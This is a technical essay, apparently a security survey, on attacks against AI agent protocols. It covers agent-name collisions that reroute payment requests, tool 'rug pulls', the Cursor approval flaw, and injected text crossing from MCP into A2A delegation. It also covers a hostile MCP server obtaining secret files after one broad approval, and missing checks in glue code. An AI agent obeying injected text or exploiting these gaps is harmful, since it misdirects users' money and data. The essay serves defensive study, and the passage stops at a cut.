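1. A and B share a host agent, registry, workflow or message broker. The attack does not get B admitted.
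2. B's owner can change the name on B's card, here from "Exchange rates" to "Payments".
3. The software resolves the collision in B's favor.
4. Something later selects an agent by that name. A host agent that sends invoices straight to a fixed address has no such step.
5. The company trusts A with something it doesn't trust B with. If the two were interchangeable, the mix-up might cause only errors or downtime.

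To carry out this attack, a stranger on the internet must first get an agent admitted or break into one. This requirement limits the attack, but less so for a company that uses a marketplace or connects its agents to its partners' agents, because such a company will often admit agents that it trusts to different degrees.

The third condition depends on the resolver, the code that turns a name into a connection. A first-match resolver searches a list in order and takes the first entry with the right name. If the host agent loaded B's card before A's, B's connection comes first, so every request for "Payments" goes to B even though A's connection is also in the list under that name.

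A last-write resolver keeps a table with one slot per name. Loading A's card puts A's connection in the "Payments" slot, and loading B's card afterwards replaces it with B's. The host agent then has no connection to A.

| Loading order | First-match resolver | Last-write resolver |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A gets the invoice | B gets the invoice |
| B, then A | B gets the invoice | A gets the invoice |

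Reversing the order changes which agent gets the invoice but doesn't fix the flaw. Making the model more resistant to manipulation wouldn't help either, because the request will go to B even if the model correctly chooses "Payments".

### Results from seven implementations

Kumar traced the path from loading an agent's card to sending a request in one version of each of seven implementations, from six organizations. Six of the implementations connect to other agents directly. To test these, Kumar created two harmless stand-in agents, A and B, with the same name and recorded which one the software called. All six called B when the request was meant for A.

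| Implementation | What the card's name becomes | Which agent gets the request |
|---|---|---|
| Google ADK for Python | Local agent name | First match, after a warning |
| Google ADK for TypeScript | Local agent name | First match |
| BeeAI Framework | Name of a tool for handing over tasks | First match |
| UiPath LangChain | Name of a generated tool | Last one loaded |
| Mozilla Any-Agent | Name of a generated tool | Last one loaded |
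| AutoDev | Key in the tables of cards and connections | Last one loaded |
| Solace Agent Mesh | Registry key, message topic and queue | Depends on the broker's settings |

The seventh, Solace Agent Mesh, uses a broker, a service that passes messages between agents. A and B share one route named after the card. Kumar showed that the software publishes A's request to this shared route, but didn't run a real broker. Depending on the queue and access settings, B might intercept the request, wait as a standby or block its delivery.

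The Google results also need caution because the tests gave two agents the same local name by hand. Google's registry helpers take that name from the card, but Kumar didn't show that an attacker with few privileges could get such a card into a real registry. The seven implementations don't provide a failure rate, because Kumar kept only those in which a card's name selects the route and duplicate names don't stop the program.

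B receives the invoice with the supplier's bank details and can return a false receipt, making the company's books show a payment the supplier never got. But Kumar saw none of A's credentials reach B, and B never gained direct use of A's tools. The software usually picked B's complete connection, with B's own settings, instead of combining B's address with A's password.

This was not always a deliberate safeguard. BeeAI rebuilt the selected agent without its original connection settings, and the AutoDev path had no setting for separate credentials. Solace is riskier because it attaches the caller's configuration to the request. If a company has put delegated tokens in that configuration and B can read from the shared route, B gets the tokens too.

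In UiPath and BeeAI, B's reply also became input to a model that could use a tool that B couldn't call directly. Kumar scripted the model's decision to use the tool, so the tests show that this path exists but not how often a real model would follow it.

### Working controls and copied samples

Kumar also found seven implementations that avoid the problem. Five reject duplicates: Microsoft's Semantic Kernel for .NET and Agent Framework for Python, Google's ADK for Java and for Go, and Strands Agents for TypeScript. Another, python-a2a, adds a suffix to later duplicates. This prevents silent replacement, but the names depend on loading order and can change from one run to the next. Agno routes by an identifier that the operator controls. Developers can therefore use A2A without introducing the flaw, and Google's software includes both safe and unsafe implementations.

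Even so, the unsafe pattern has spread through sample code. At least six paths in the A2A project's own samples fetch cards from addresses that the operator configured, then store the connections under the names on the cards. Kumar searched GitHub for the exact line of code and looked at the first 100 matching files, which came from 83 public repositories. The repositories include forks, tutorials and workshop material, so the figure shows that developers copy the pattern but not how many live systems use it.

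These samples start with a usable identifier, the address that the operator entered, but discard it in favor of a name that a stranger can change. Kumar's main recommendation is to keep an identifier from enrollment onward, tie it to the configured address or the expected key, and use it for every route, permission and broker queue. Names would then be only for display. Older software that accepts only names should refuse duplicates rather than just warn about them, since Google's ADK for Python gave a warning and still called B.

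In the project's sample code, changing only B's name sent the request back to A. Rejecting duplicates stopped the call before either agent received anything.

### Changes between approval and use

Even if the request reaches the right agent, that agent may have changed since the company approved it. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, in which a program acts on the result of a check after the thing it checked has changed. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) credits *Mind the Gap* (2025) with the first dedicated study of such gaps in LLM agents. According to the survey, later work found the same problem in ten open-source browser agents, because a web page can change after the agent plans an action and before it acts.

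One countermeasure in *Mind the Gap* rewrites the user's request so that the agent confirms the current state immediately before acting. This relies on a model to follow the rewritten request, but for an agent card, ordinary code can do the check.

The gap can last for months when the item checked is a card. The A2A Project recommends standard web caching, so a client may keep using a saved copy with an outdated address. A March proposal to the IETF (2026) notes that card updates don't spread across domains, so clients elsewhere may have stale information. Fetching the card again before each call solves that problem, but the host agent must then compare the new card with the approved one, as it would for a fixed peer.

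An attacker can exploit the gap by getting a harmless tool approved and then changing it, which is known as a "rug pull". *ETDI* (2025) gives the example of a tool called "Daily Wallpaper". After users have approved it, the provider keeps its name and version number but adds code that searches their documents for financial terms and uploads the matching files. MCP clients often approve a tool by its name and don't recheck its full definition at later calls, so users see no new prompt.

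*MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to MCP, lists other versions of this attack. A provider can replace a tool's description after a security review, move the tool to another server or put a backdoor in its code. The backdoor is the hardest to notice because everything the client can read about the tool stays the same.

### The Cursor flaw

In the code editor Cursor, a similar flaw let an attacker run commands on a colleague's computer. Cursor reads MCP settings from a file in the project folder, which teammates often share through a code repository. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the server, and the command's arguments. The security researchers Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, showed that Cursor tied the user's approval to the name alone:

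1. The attacker adds an entry with a harmless command to the shared repository.
2. A colleague opens the project, sees Cursor's prompt and approves the entry.
3. The attacker changes the command but keeps the name.
4. The colleague's copy updates, and Cursor runs the new command without asking. It runs the command again every time the colleague opens the project.

Cursor confirmed in its advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), that the swap triggered no warning or new prompt. Intruder's *CVE-2025-54136* lists a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The attacker needed write access to the repository or to the user's own files, which teammates often have but strangers rarely do.

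Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. In that version, any change to an entry, even an added space, brings up the approval prompt again. The approval now depends on the entry's content, but that content is only a command. If the command starts a package published by someone else, the publisher can change the package while the entry stays the same.

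### What a pinned hash proves

A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from content, and in practice any change to the content produces a different hash. Pinning means saving the hash at approval and checking before each use that the content still produces the same one.

A matching hash shows that the content is identical to what the company approved. It doesn't show who wrote the content or whether it is true, and it covers only the fields that were hashed. If the software hashes a tool's description but not the server's address, an attacker can change the address and the hashes will still match.

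### What a signed card proves

A signature ties an agent card to a key. To verify the signature, an A2A client removes the signatures and default values from the card, puts the rest into a standard form and uses the signer's public key to check the signature against the result. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, part of the manual for an agent framework, an encrypted connection identifies the server only for that connection, while a signature stays with the card when a registry passes it on or a client stores it.

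The value of the check depends on where the client gets the public key. The signature can include an address for downloading the key. Ghumare describes "shadowing", in which a fake card copies a trusted one and changes only the address for calls. If B's owner signs such a copy with a new key and includes that key's download address, the signature will be valid. The client can detect the fraud only if it already has A's key or a record of where that key should come from.

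A2A makes signing optional and only recommends that clients verify signatures. An AG2 client with verification turned on rejects every unsigned card, because otherwise an attacker could delete the signature. In *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) found that optional signatures led to serious integrity flaws in another protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol.

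The table compares the two methods in the payments example, assuming the company saved both A's key and a hash of A's whole card.

| What happens after approval | Pinned hash of A's card | Signature checked against A's key |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider puts a new address in A's card | Caught | Caught |
| A's operator changes the address and signs the card again | Caught | Accepted |
| Somebody supplies an older card that A's operator signed | Caught | Accepted |
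| A's operator changes the software but not the card | Missed | Missed |
| A's domain gets a new owner, who keeps serving the same card | Missed | Missed |
| The resolver sends A's request to B | Missed | Missed |

The hash also blocks legitimate updates until somebody reviews them, which could become tiresome if the card changes often. To avoid this, a company might pin only the address, the login settings and the key. A's operator could then reword the description without a review, which is safe if no model reads it.

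To detect that A's domain has a new owner, the client needs proof from the server that answers the call. In AID's optional check, the client sends a challenge and the server signs it with a key published in the domain's record. Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof* notes that this proves the server has the key but not that it has agreed to act for that domain, which must be checked separately. The new owner could also publish a new key, so the client should compare the published key with the one it saved at approval.

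None of these methods would detect the changed software in the fourth row or a false claim in an authentic card.

### The confused deputy

The remedy for each failure so far has been to reconnect things that were split across separate steps, which raises the question of whether they should have been split at all. There is a long-standing argument in computer security that naming a thing and having authority over it should be kept together.

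*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory.

Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that file, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

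The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to indicate which one it was using. Hardy considers having it check file names, but users had good reasons to write to other directories, and the billing file wasn't the only one that needed protection. Tymshare then let programs switch explicitly between two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. By Hardy's last count, the rules for opening a file contained fourteen logical operators.

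Hardy blamed the problem on using one mechanism to identify the file the compiler should write to and another to give it permission. A capability both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give.

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, turn this into a general principle, "No Designation Without Authority", where designation means indicating which resource one wants. They also warn against ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it, as when Unix checks file permissions in the background. When designation and authority travel separately, the program that recombines them is likely to become a confused deputy. Making them inseparable prevents an attacker from directing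 a program to a resource that the attacker has no right to use.

A host agent with separate discovery and execution fits this description closely. Discovery supplies an address, the company's settings supply a standing permission to pay, and the host agent combines them when it makes the call. The name collisions and the Cursor flaw have the same structure, since the approval was attached to a name and an outsider could change what the name referred to. Adding checks may not be enough, as the difficulties with file names at Tymshare show.

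The collision tests also somewhat support the capability argument. One reason A's credentials didn't reach B is that several implementations kept each agent's settings inside that agent's connection. Suppose a host agent instead kept connections in one table and credentials in another, both keyed by display name. If B replaced A only in the connection table, the host agent would send A's credential to B.

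### Independent decisions and bound facts

This argument is about how a program uses authority, not about who should grant it.

In the systems that Miller and colleagues favor, Alice can give Bob access to Carol only if Alice already has access to both of them. Someone who distrusts Bob can keep Alice from getting access to him. This admission decision comes before Alice can pass Bob any capability. The object-capability approach therefore keeps independent decisions, but it requires them when authority is granted instead of relying on a lookup at the time of use.

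Open discovery also involves two kinds of authority. A registry could reasonably return B's address and permission to call B as a single capability, because B's owner is entitled to grant that permission. Only the company, not the registry or B's owner, can grant the right to spend the company's money.

The two views are compatible if each decision is independent and the facts it was based on stay together afterwards:

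| Independent decision | Who makes it | Facts to keep together afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| May this agent handle payments? | The company | Its identifier, address, key, login server and approved card |
| May this payment go ahead? | The company | The chosen agent, invoice, payee's account, amount and expiry time |
| May this caller order payments? | Agent A's operator | The caller's identity, its permission and the agent that the permission is for |

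In the payments example, the company would create one record when it approved A, and every later step would refer to that record. B could still call itself "Payments", but B's record would contain no permission to pay.

The company can also keep the power to withdraw its approval. Miller and colleagues describe a forwarder, a small program that passes messages between two parties. The company could give the host agent access to a forwarder for A and keep the ability to turn it off, which would stop all further calls at once. The host agent would never need to look A up by name.

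Sources partly disagree about whether to check again at the moment of use. Hardy sees it as an advantage that a capability needs no such check, because holding it is sufficient proof of permission. The WebAgents tests suggest that holding it isn't enough when the thing approved can change. A forwarder lets the company withdraw permission but doesn't protect against A's operator changing the address, so the host agent still has to compare cards before it calls.

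Bucci, Caballero and colleagues point out in a working draft, *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, that the kinds of capability suited to networks all depend on secrets, and that nobody knows whether a clever prompt could make an LLM agent reveal them. The draft includes a proposal by Alan Karp to have an ordinary program, instead of the agent, hold the secrets and use them on the agent's behalf. The program could also block dangerous requests.

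Bucci and colleagues add that a permission covering several resources brings back the confused deputy problem, because its holder must still name which one to use. For example, if a capability allowed any payment through agent A, text from B's card could still influence the payee or the amount. If the capability covered only one invoice, account and amount, the text could at most affect whether and when the host agent uses it.

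## Glue code between agents and the checks lost in it

The company's record for agent A protects the invoice only if the code that makes the call checks that record. That code is usually glue code, custom code that joins components not built to work together. The term is old, but it became common in machine-learning engineering through *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley and colleagues at Google. They observed that teams who adopt a general-purpose machine-learning package write large amounts of code just to get data into and out of it. They suggested, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a mature system might be at most 5% machine learning and at least 95% glue code. One remedy they proposed was to put such packages behind a common interface, which is roughly what MCP and A2A do for tools and agents.

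Between agents, glue code does five main jobs, and each includes a security decision:

| Job | In the payments example | Decision inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Translate formats | Turns the invoice into an A2A message | Which data leaves the company |
| Map names to connections | Finds the connection for "Payments" | Which agent gets the invoice |
| Attach credentials | Adds the token for ordering payments | Who receives the token |
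| Pass on outputs | Puts the receipt into the model's context | Which outside text the model reads |
| Retry on failure | Sends the invoice again after a timeout | Whether to risk paying twice |

These decisions end up in glue code by default because it is often the only place that has the registry's answer, the invoice and the company's credential. The registry doesn't record which agents the company has approved, and the agent that receives the invoice can't check whether the company meant to send it there. The protocols mostly leave these decisions to developers. *How protocols turn agentic AI into a game of telephone* (Higgins, 2025) quotes Petros Efstathopoulos of the cybersecurity organization RSAC as saying, "The protocol is there just to create the connection."

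A missing check also produces no error. Code without an approved list pays every invoice correctly as long as the registry puts agent A first, so a developer who tests only ordinary payments won't notice that the check is missing.

Developers can, for example, decide how to handle credentials without giving it any thought. In October 2025 the security company Astrix examined over 5,200 open-source MCP servers. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) reports that 88% of them require credentials and 53% rely on long-lived secrets such as API keys. Such a key usually works for every request until somebody revokes it. The glue code can attach the key or leave it out, but can't limit its use to one invoice.

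### A sample application, step by step

A June 2026 post by AGNTCY, the open-source project behind the Agent Directory Service, shows how much can depend on a few lines. It contains a small program in the Go language that finds an agent or tool for a task and calls it. AGNTCY describes the snippets as "simplified for clarity" and keeps complete samples elsewhere, so they illustrate a pattern and may differ from what anyone runs. The program works as follows:

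1. It sends the task to a directory service on the same machine and receives a list of entries. Each entry has an identifier, a type and a web address.
2. It takes the first entry and asks the directory to verify the signature on the record behind the identifier. If this fails, it skips the entry.
3. It asks whether the directory has verified the publisher's name. If not, it prints a warning and continues.
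4. It calls the entry's web address, using the method for that type.
5. If the call returns no error, the program stops. Otherwise it goes back to step 2 with the next entry.

A comment in the code describes the last step as "First trusted, working capability wins". Suppose the accounts department used this program and the directory listed agent B before agent A.

The program does check signatures, and it skips an entry if the check fails or the directory can't complete it. But the request in the sample specifies only which record to verify, not whose signature the company expects, so agent B passes with its own signature.

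The naming check might catch B if its record claimed somebody else's name. The program would then print a warning and immediately send B the invoice, before anyone could read the warning. AGNTCY doesn't explain this choice. Perhaps many honest publishers haven't verified their names, and a strict check would reject them too. Continuing despite a warning may be acceptable when requesting a weather report, but it is hard to justify for a payment.

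The program stops at the first call that works, so the directory's ordering determines which agent gets the invoice. The post's diagram includes a step that selects the top entry, but the code simply starts at the top of the list. The program never checks whether the company wants either agent to handle its money.

"Works" also means only that the call returned no error, so the program reports success even if B keeps the money and sends a false receipt. The program can also mistake a success for a failure, even if both agents are honest. Suppose it tries A first and A pays the €4,800, but the connection drops before A's reply arrives. The program then sends the same invoice to B, which may pay it again.

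A less visible problem lies between steps 2 and 4. The signature check covers the record behind the identifier, but the call uses the web address in the directory's entry, and the snippets don't check that this address matches the record. It should match if the directory honestly generates the entry from the record. But a dishonest directory could combine A's identifier with B's address, so the signature check would succeed and the invoice would then go to B. This is the same kind of missing binding described for names and cards, except that here the identifier and the address arrive in the same entry.

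The directory also supplies the entry's type, which determines what the program does with the address. For an MCP server or an A2A agent, the program sends a request. For a skill, a comment tells the developer to download the text at the address and execute it. AGNTCY's publishing example stores a hash of the skill's text in the signed record, so the code that runs the skill could check the download against it, but the snippets don't show such a check.

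A developer could close most of these gaps with little code. The program would take the address from the verified record, reject any agent that isn't on the company's approved list, and wait for a human when it's unclear whether a payment went through. The directory's design allows these checks because the directory only answers searches and never calls an agent itself.

### What the protocols leave unspecified

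In their March preprint *AgentRFC*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) tried to systematically identify what agent protocols leave to developers. They defined six layers that a complete protocol should specify and compared four protocols against them: MCP, A2A, ANP and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP).

| Layer | What it should settle | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|
| Transport security | How to encrypt the connection | None |
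| Message transport | The format and boundaries of messages | MCP and ANP |
| Session and resilience | How a session starts, pauses and ends | All four |
| Identity and trust | Who an agent is and what it can do | All four |
| Operations and consent | When the user has to agree | All four |
| Audit and accountability | Which actions leave a record | All four |

They also turned the protocols' rules into formal models. For MCP, they extracted 37 rules from eight documents and rewrote them in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing how a system can change from one state to the next. A program called a model checker then explores every state that a small version of the system can reach. If it finds a state that breaks a security principle, it reports the steps that lead there.

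One of the eleven principles concerns delegation. For any two agents a and b:

delegation(a, b) ⊆ capabilities(a)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", so an agent may pass on only powers it already has. If the company lets agent A order one bank transfer, A must not be able to give a subcontractor access to the company's supplier records. A2A has no rule that enforces this, so the model checker can reach a state where the subcontractor has more power than A.

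The models produced 33 violations out of a possible 55 (eleven principles for each of five protocols). The five protocols are the four above and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents. Zheng and Zhang then turned the reported steps into tests and ran 42 of them on official development kits for two protocols and on official reference servers.

A "violation" in the count of 33 need not mean that a protocol breaks its own rules. Zheng and Zhang distinguish mandatory requirements, recommendations, protections that the specification never mentions, and areas that it leaves undefined. Of nine examples they list, only two involve a mandatory requirement. One is MCP's rule that servers must sanitize what their tools return, which the reference kit doesn't do. Whoever writes the server therefore has to do it, and nobody has a reliable way to remove instructions from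 ordinary language.

Whether a specification omits a check or only recommends it matters less for glue code, because the developer has to add the check either way.

The models are also limited because they contain only two or three agents with two capabilities each, and because people had to interpret the specifications to build them. Several findings are already dated because they concern MCP sessions, including how to revoke credentials when one closes, and MCP removed sessions in July 2026. The results for ANP are doubtful because Zheng and Zhang call it the "Agent Negotiation Protocol" and say it is for negotiations among several parties, which doesn't fit the Agent Network Protocol that Chang and colleagues designed.

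### When a bridge joins two protocols

A bridge is a program that takes what arrives over one protocol and uses it in another. A host agent acts as a bridge if it reads an invoice through an MCP tool and then delegates the payment over A2A. Hostile text in the tool's output could lead the host to delegate more than the payment, such as access to the file of suppliers' bank details. MCP's rules cover the tool's output and A2A's cover the delegation, but neither covers how the host uses that output to decide what to delegate.

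Zheng and Zhang built five models of such combinations, with 21 rules that should still hold when the parts work together. The model checker found violations of 20. The worst pattern, which broke all five of its rules, was a chain in which one tool server passes requests to another. Text injected at the second server reached the client through the first, and credentials could travel in the other direction to a server the client had never approved. In another pattern, one protocol requires the user's consent before a sensitive action and the other doesn't, so a bridge can bypass the user by routing the action through the second.

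The result of 20 out of 21 is better evidence about the specifications than about software in use. No protocol specifies what a bridge must check, so the bridges in the models check very little, which largely explains the violations. A real bridge could compare each delegation with the company's policy and log both sides.

Zheng and Zhang present these failures as secure protocols becoming insecure when combined, but their leading example doesn't quite show this. It starts with unsanitized MCP output, which is already a weakness in MCP, and the bridge then lets the damage spread further. That is still a good reason to examine the whole path, but securing MCP would also have helped.

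How often this happens in real software is still unknown. In their preprint, Zheng and Zhang call their composition findings preliminary, and they are withholding the detailed traces and some confirmed flaws until developers have had time to fix them.

*Protocol Pivoting*, a May 2026 preprint, describes the same danger from the attacker's side. An attacker gets in through one protocol and uses the trust between protocols to gain powers that only another one offers. In the paper's three scenarios, the attacker moves from MCP to A2A through delegation that the receiving agent trusts without question, moves from A2A to MCP by impersonating an agent, or injects text that crosses from one protocol to the other. The paper attributes the danger to the protocols' security models, each of which assumes that its protocol operates alone.

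### The same missing check in five servers

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, has looked for this kind of weakness in deployed code. In May 2026, Mohiuddin argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would make the same mistake. According to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), five organizations had fixed the same type of flaw by October after Mohiuddin reported it: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

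The flaw is server-side request forgery, as in login discovery, but here it occurs when an agent calls a tool. The MCP server takes all or part of an address from the agent and sends a request to it without checking the destination.

Google's MCP Toolbox shows how a partial check can fail. According to Google's description in NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US vulnerability database, the toolbox cleaned the values it received, but its web client followed redirects without restriction and never checked the final address. A harmless-looking request could therefore reach an internal system. The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google rated its severity at 8.0 out of 10, with no reported exploit. The fix added lists of allowed and blocked addresses, and protection against domains that change where they point between the check and the request.

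The clearest example of a check lost in glue code is JPMorgan's server for searching documentation, which had two tools that fetched web pages. One checked the domain against an approved list, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that, Stanciuc reports, never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. The team had therefore added that ability but restricted it in only one of the two tools. Mohiuddin rated the flaw medium severity, and JPMorgan has fixed it.

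Fixing such flaws can take more than one attempt. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53509* (2026) describes another open-data server, ckan-mcp-server, whose developers responded to an earlier report by filtering out IP addresses, but attackers could still bypass the filter.

Mohiuddin sees the five fixes as proof that the May argument was right. They show that teams with very different resources can leave out the same check, and five US federal servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have open findings. But Mohiuddin was looking for this flaw, and the five cases don't show how many servers had the check. Request forgery is also common in ordinary web software. The cases support the narrower conclusion that developers who write a tool for an agent often trust the agent's input as they would a colleague's. None of the five required an attacker to cross from one protocol into another, so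 the scenarios in *Protocol Pivoting* still need separate tests.

### Stale addresses and broad approvals

Glue code also depends on saved data, such as server addresses and user approvals. *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) summarizes OX Security's September 2026 analysis of 15,465 MCP servers from three public registries. The servers used 5,095 different hostnames. Over 2% of these (more than 100) no longer led to a server, and some were available to buy. Someone who bought one could set up a server at that hostname and receive requests from every client that still had the old address, without any change to the registry entry or the client's settings.

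Nearly 16% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, including in Russia and China. OX warns that MCP doesn't account for geographic region, so a company that keeps its data in one country may have agents that send it to another. This matters to companies with legal duties about where data may go. A server's location abroad isn't evidence that it is unsafe, and a European company might instead worry about data going to the United States.

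OX also tested how far one approval extends, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with the Haiku 3.5 model. A hostile MCP server requested access to a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested sensitive files, including a .env file, where developers often keep passwords and keys. It received them without another approval prompt.

Anthropic replied that this is the documented behavior and that the model's ability to spot malicious content is not a security boundary. The second point is clearly right, so a newer model wouldn't settle the matter. The first is a weaker defense, because a user who has just seen a request for one harmless file may not realize that the approval covers every file. With payments, this would be like an employee approving a €10 test payment and thereby also approving the €4,800 one. Narrower approvals would mean more prompts,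 though.

Large counts from automated scans should be treated with caution. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* used AI agents to search 19,000 MCP servers for flaws. The first agent reported 17,558 flaws, and a second removed obvious errors, leaving just over 15,000. An agent built on another model then checked a random sample of 2,287 and accepted only 438, or 19%. At that rate, about 2,900 of the 15,000 would remain before human review.

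### Where integration code breaks

Studies of ordinary bugs cover a wider range of problems than searches for a single flaw. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) collected 3,282 bug reports from 279 projects that provide MCP servers and classified the 407 that concerned MCP itself. About 32% of the faults were between the server and its tools, 29% were between the server and the application that uses it, and 27% involved installing and running the server. Only 5% were general programming mistakes.

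Taraghi and colleagues conclude that faults concentrate at the boundaries between components. This is partly because they selected reports about a protocol for connecting components and then sorted them by location. Their survey of developers is more informative about what goes wrong. The most common fault, which 67% of respondents had met, was in handling a tool's response after the software had successfully found and called the tool. Problems with tool authentication took the most effort to fix, which might lead a hurried developer to choose a broad, permanent key.

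*A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (Owotogbe, Kumara et al., 2026) sorts 833 confirmed runtime faults into 27 types. In a survey of 55 server developers, respondents had encountered 20 of the 27 types on average, though fewer than 5% of the people invited took part.

Most of these faults affect reliability, not security, but a few would matter a great deal in a program like AGNTCY's sample. If a tool failed but reported success, the sample would stop with the invoice unpaid. Software can also accept a setting and then ignore it. In one project, a user had turned off the logging of response contents, but a second component had it turned on and silently overrode the user's choice. If the responses contained suppliers' bank details, these would be logged without the user's knowledge.

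Owotogbe and colleagues point out that a server can compile and start normally while violating the protocol, so build-time checks won't find such faults. Their sample can't show how common the faults are, because they chose the 200 projects with the most fault reports. They collected the data in September 2025, before MCP's latest revision.

Both studies cover servers, but much of the glue code in the payments example belongs to the host agent. Two other papers study bugs on the agent side. *When Agents Fail* (2026) labeled 1,268 bugs in LLM agents by type, cause, effect and component, excluding repositories run by the makers of the underlying libraries. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examines bugs that appear only when the model gives a particular response, using four widely used projects, including LangChain and OpenAI's Codex. These bugs are hard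 to test for because the same code may handle a hundred responses correctly and fail on the next.

### Does a common standard remove glue code?

One argument for a shared protocol is that it reduces the number of integrations developers have to write. Connecting ten applications to twenty services may take 10 × 20 = 200 custom integrations. With a shared protocol, each application and each service needs only one adapter, or 10 + 20 = 30 in total. Owotogbe and colleagues describe MCP as a replacement for integrations written separately for each application, and Cui, Chao and Du made a similar argument when they complained about writing glue code for every agent framework.

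Fewer adapters should also mean fewer places to forget a check, and shared development kits can spread improvements quickly. Kale reports that all four of MCP's main kits supported the July 2026 revision by the end of its first day.

There is also good evidence for the opposing view, that a standard moves glue code instead of removing it. Among the bug reports that Taraghi and colleagues collected, 383 fell into groups specific to MCP, but 435 concerned a project's own integrations and configuration. The second figure is approximate because the researchers named those groups from keywords and samples, but it suggests that projects still had plenty of custom code to maintain after adopting the standard. The name-collision study found that some implementations of A2A sent the request to the wrong agent, while others rejected duplicate names.

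Having several standards can also create new glue code. According to AGNTCY, the ecosystem has split into formats that each describe the same tool or agent differently. Its sample handles this with a list of cases, one for each type of entry, and a developer adds a case whenever a new type appears. Adding a case is much less work than writing a custom integration. But each case is a separate route to execution, so a check that the developer adds to the A2A route doesn't protect the skills route.

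The two views are partly about different things. A standard removes much of the code that translates formats, which takes the most work of the five jobs but is probably the least important for security. Code must still choose a connection, attach a credential, pass on outputs and retry, and these jobs involve most of the decisions that matter for the invoice.

Some of those checks could move into the shared kits. Each of the five organizations in Mohiuddin's reports had to repair its own code for fetching an address. If a kit provided one function that checks the destination after every redirect, developers would have less reason to write their own. But an error in that function would affect everyone who uses it, as with the start commands that MCP's kits run. Other checks depend on facts that only the company has. A kit can require a list of approved payment agents before it makes a call,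 but the company still has to decide which agents belong on the list.

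## Which layer is responsible for which check

Even a company that knows which checks it needs can be wrong about who performs them. Suppose agent B's owner lists B in a registry, whose operator confirms that the owner controls B's domain but leaves users to judge whether B is any good. The host agent's developer has read that the registry verifies its entries, so they write code that treats a listing as a sign that B is safe. The login service issues a token for B because an employee's account is in order, and B accepts an invoice because the token is valid. Each party has done its own job, but none of them has decided whether B should handle the company's money.

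In a responsibility gap, each party relies on a check that it assumes another party has made. Careful programming doesn't prevent this, because a developer won't add a check that somebody else seems to have made. Such mistakes are likely because there are many claims to check. Bu (2026) points out in *Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* that agent protocols often carry claims about the user's authority, the identity of agents and tools, and delegation, among other things. A party that can verify one of these claims often can't verify another.

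The table below compares five checks with the parties that could make them.

| Check | Discovery service or registry | Identity or login service | Host agent | Agent called | Dispute over ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who published this? | Can verify who controls a domain | Can vouch for a key or account | Can compare the key with a saved one | Can prove that it holds the key | **Disputed**: some discovery designs include this, others leave it out |
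| Is it unchanged? | Can protect the data it sends | – | Can compare it with the approved copy | Can sign its card | Little |
| Is it true? | Can test agents or collect ratings | – | Can try the agent on harmless jobs | – | **Disputed**: should discovery cover trust at all? |
| May it be called? | Can leave it out of the results | Can refuse a token for it | Can apply the company's approved list | Can refuse the caller | Little, but often nobody makes the check |
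| May it do this? | – | Can limit what a token allows | Can check each payment | Can check the caller's permission | **Partly disputed**: how should agents pass permissions on? |

Only the company can decide whether B may act for it and spend its money, so a registry or login service can at most add a safeguard. No layer is the obvious one to check whether B's description is true. B's publisher knows but may have a reason to lie, and everyone else has to test B to find out.

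"Owning" a check can mean writing the standard for it or performing it. The dispute at the IETF is about who writes the standards. A standards group can define a token that is valid for only one payee, but the company still has to request one. Developers can also skip a standardized check, or perform one that has no standard.

### A working group for discovery

The IETF group, DAWN, became a proposed group on 11 June 2026 (IETF, *Discovery of Agents, Workloads, and Named entities (dawn)*, 2026). Its aims were broad at first. Slides for its July meeting, IETF's *Discovery of Agents Workloads and named Entities*, describe an agent looking for another agent with specific capabilities, and a program looking for computers in a particular jurisdiction.

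In a mailing-list thread quoted in *Re: Comments to the DAWN proposed charter* (Farrel, 2026), Linda Dunbar pointed out that knowing an agent's address does not ensure that the path to it complies with policy. Arashmid Akhavain thought that discovery might need a "validation block" but deferred it as an implementation detail.

In June, Adrian Farrel and Wes Hardaker, the proposed group's chairs, halved the length of the draft charter. In a message quoted by Zhang (2026) in *回复: A reworked draft charter for DAWN*, they suggested that discovery probably has two stages, a fairly simple lookup followed by an exchange and negotiation of capabilities. They proposed building on existing IETF protocols, probably starting with the domain name system (DNS).

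### The Vienna meeting

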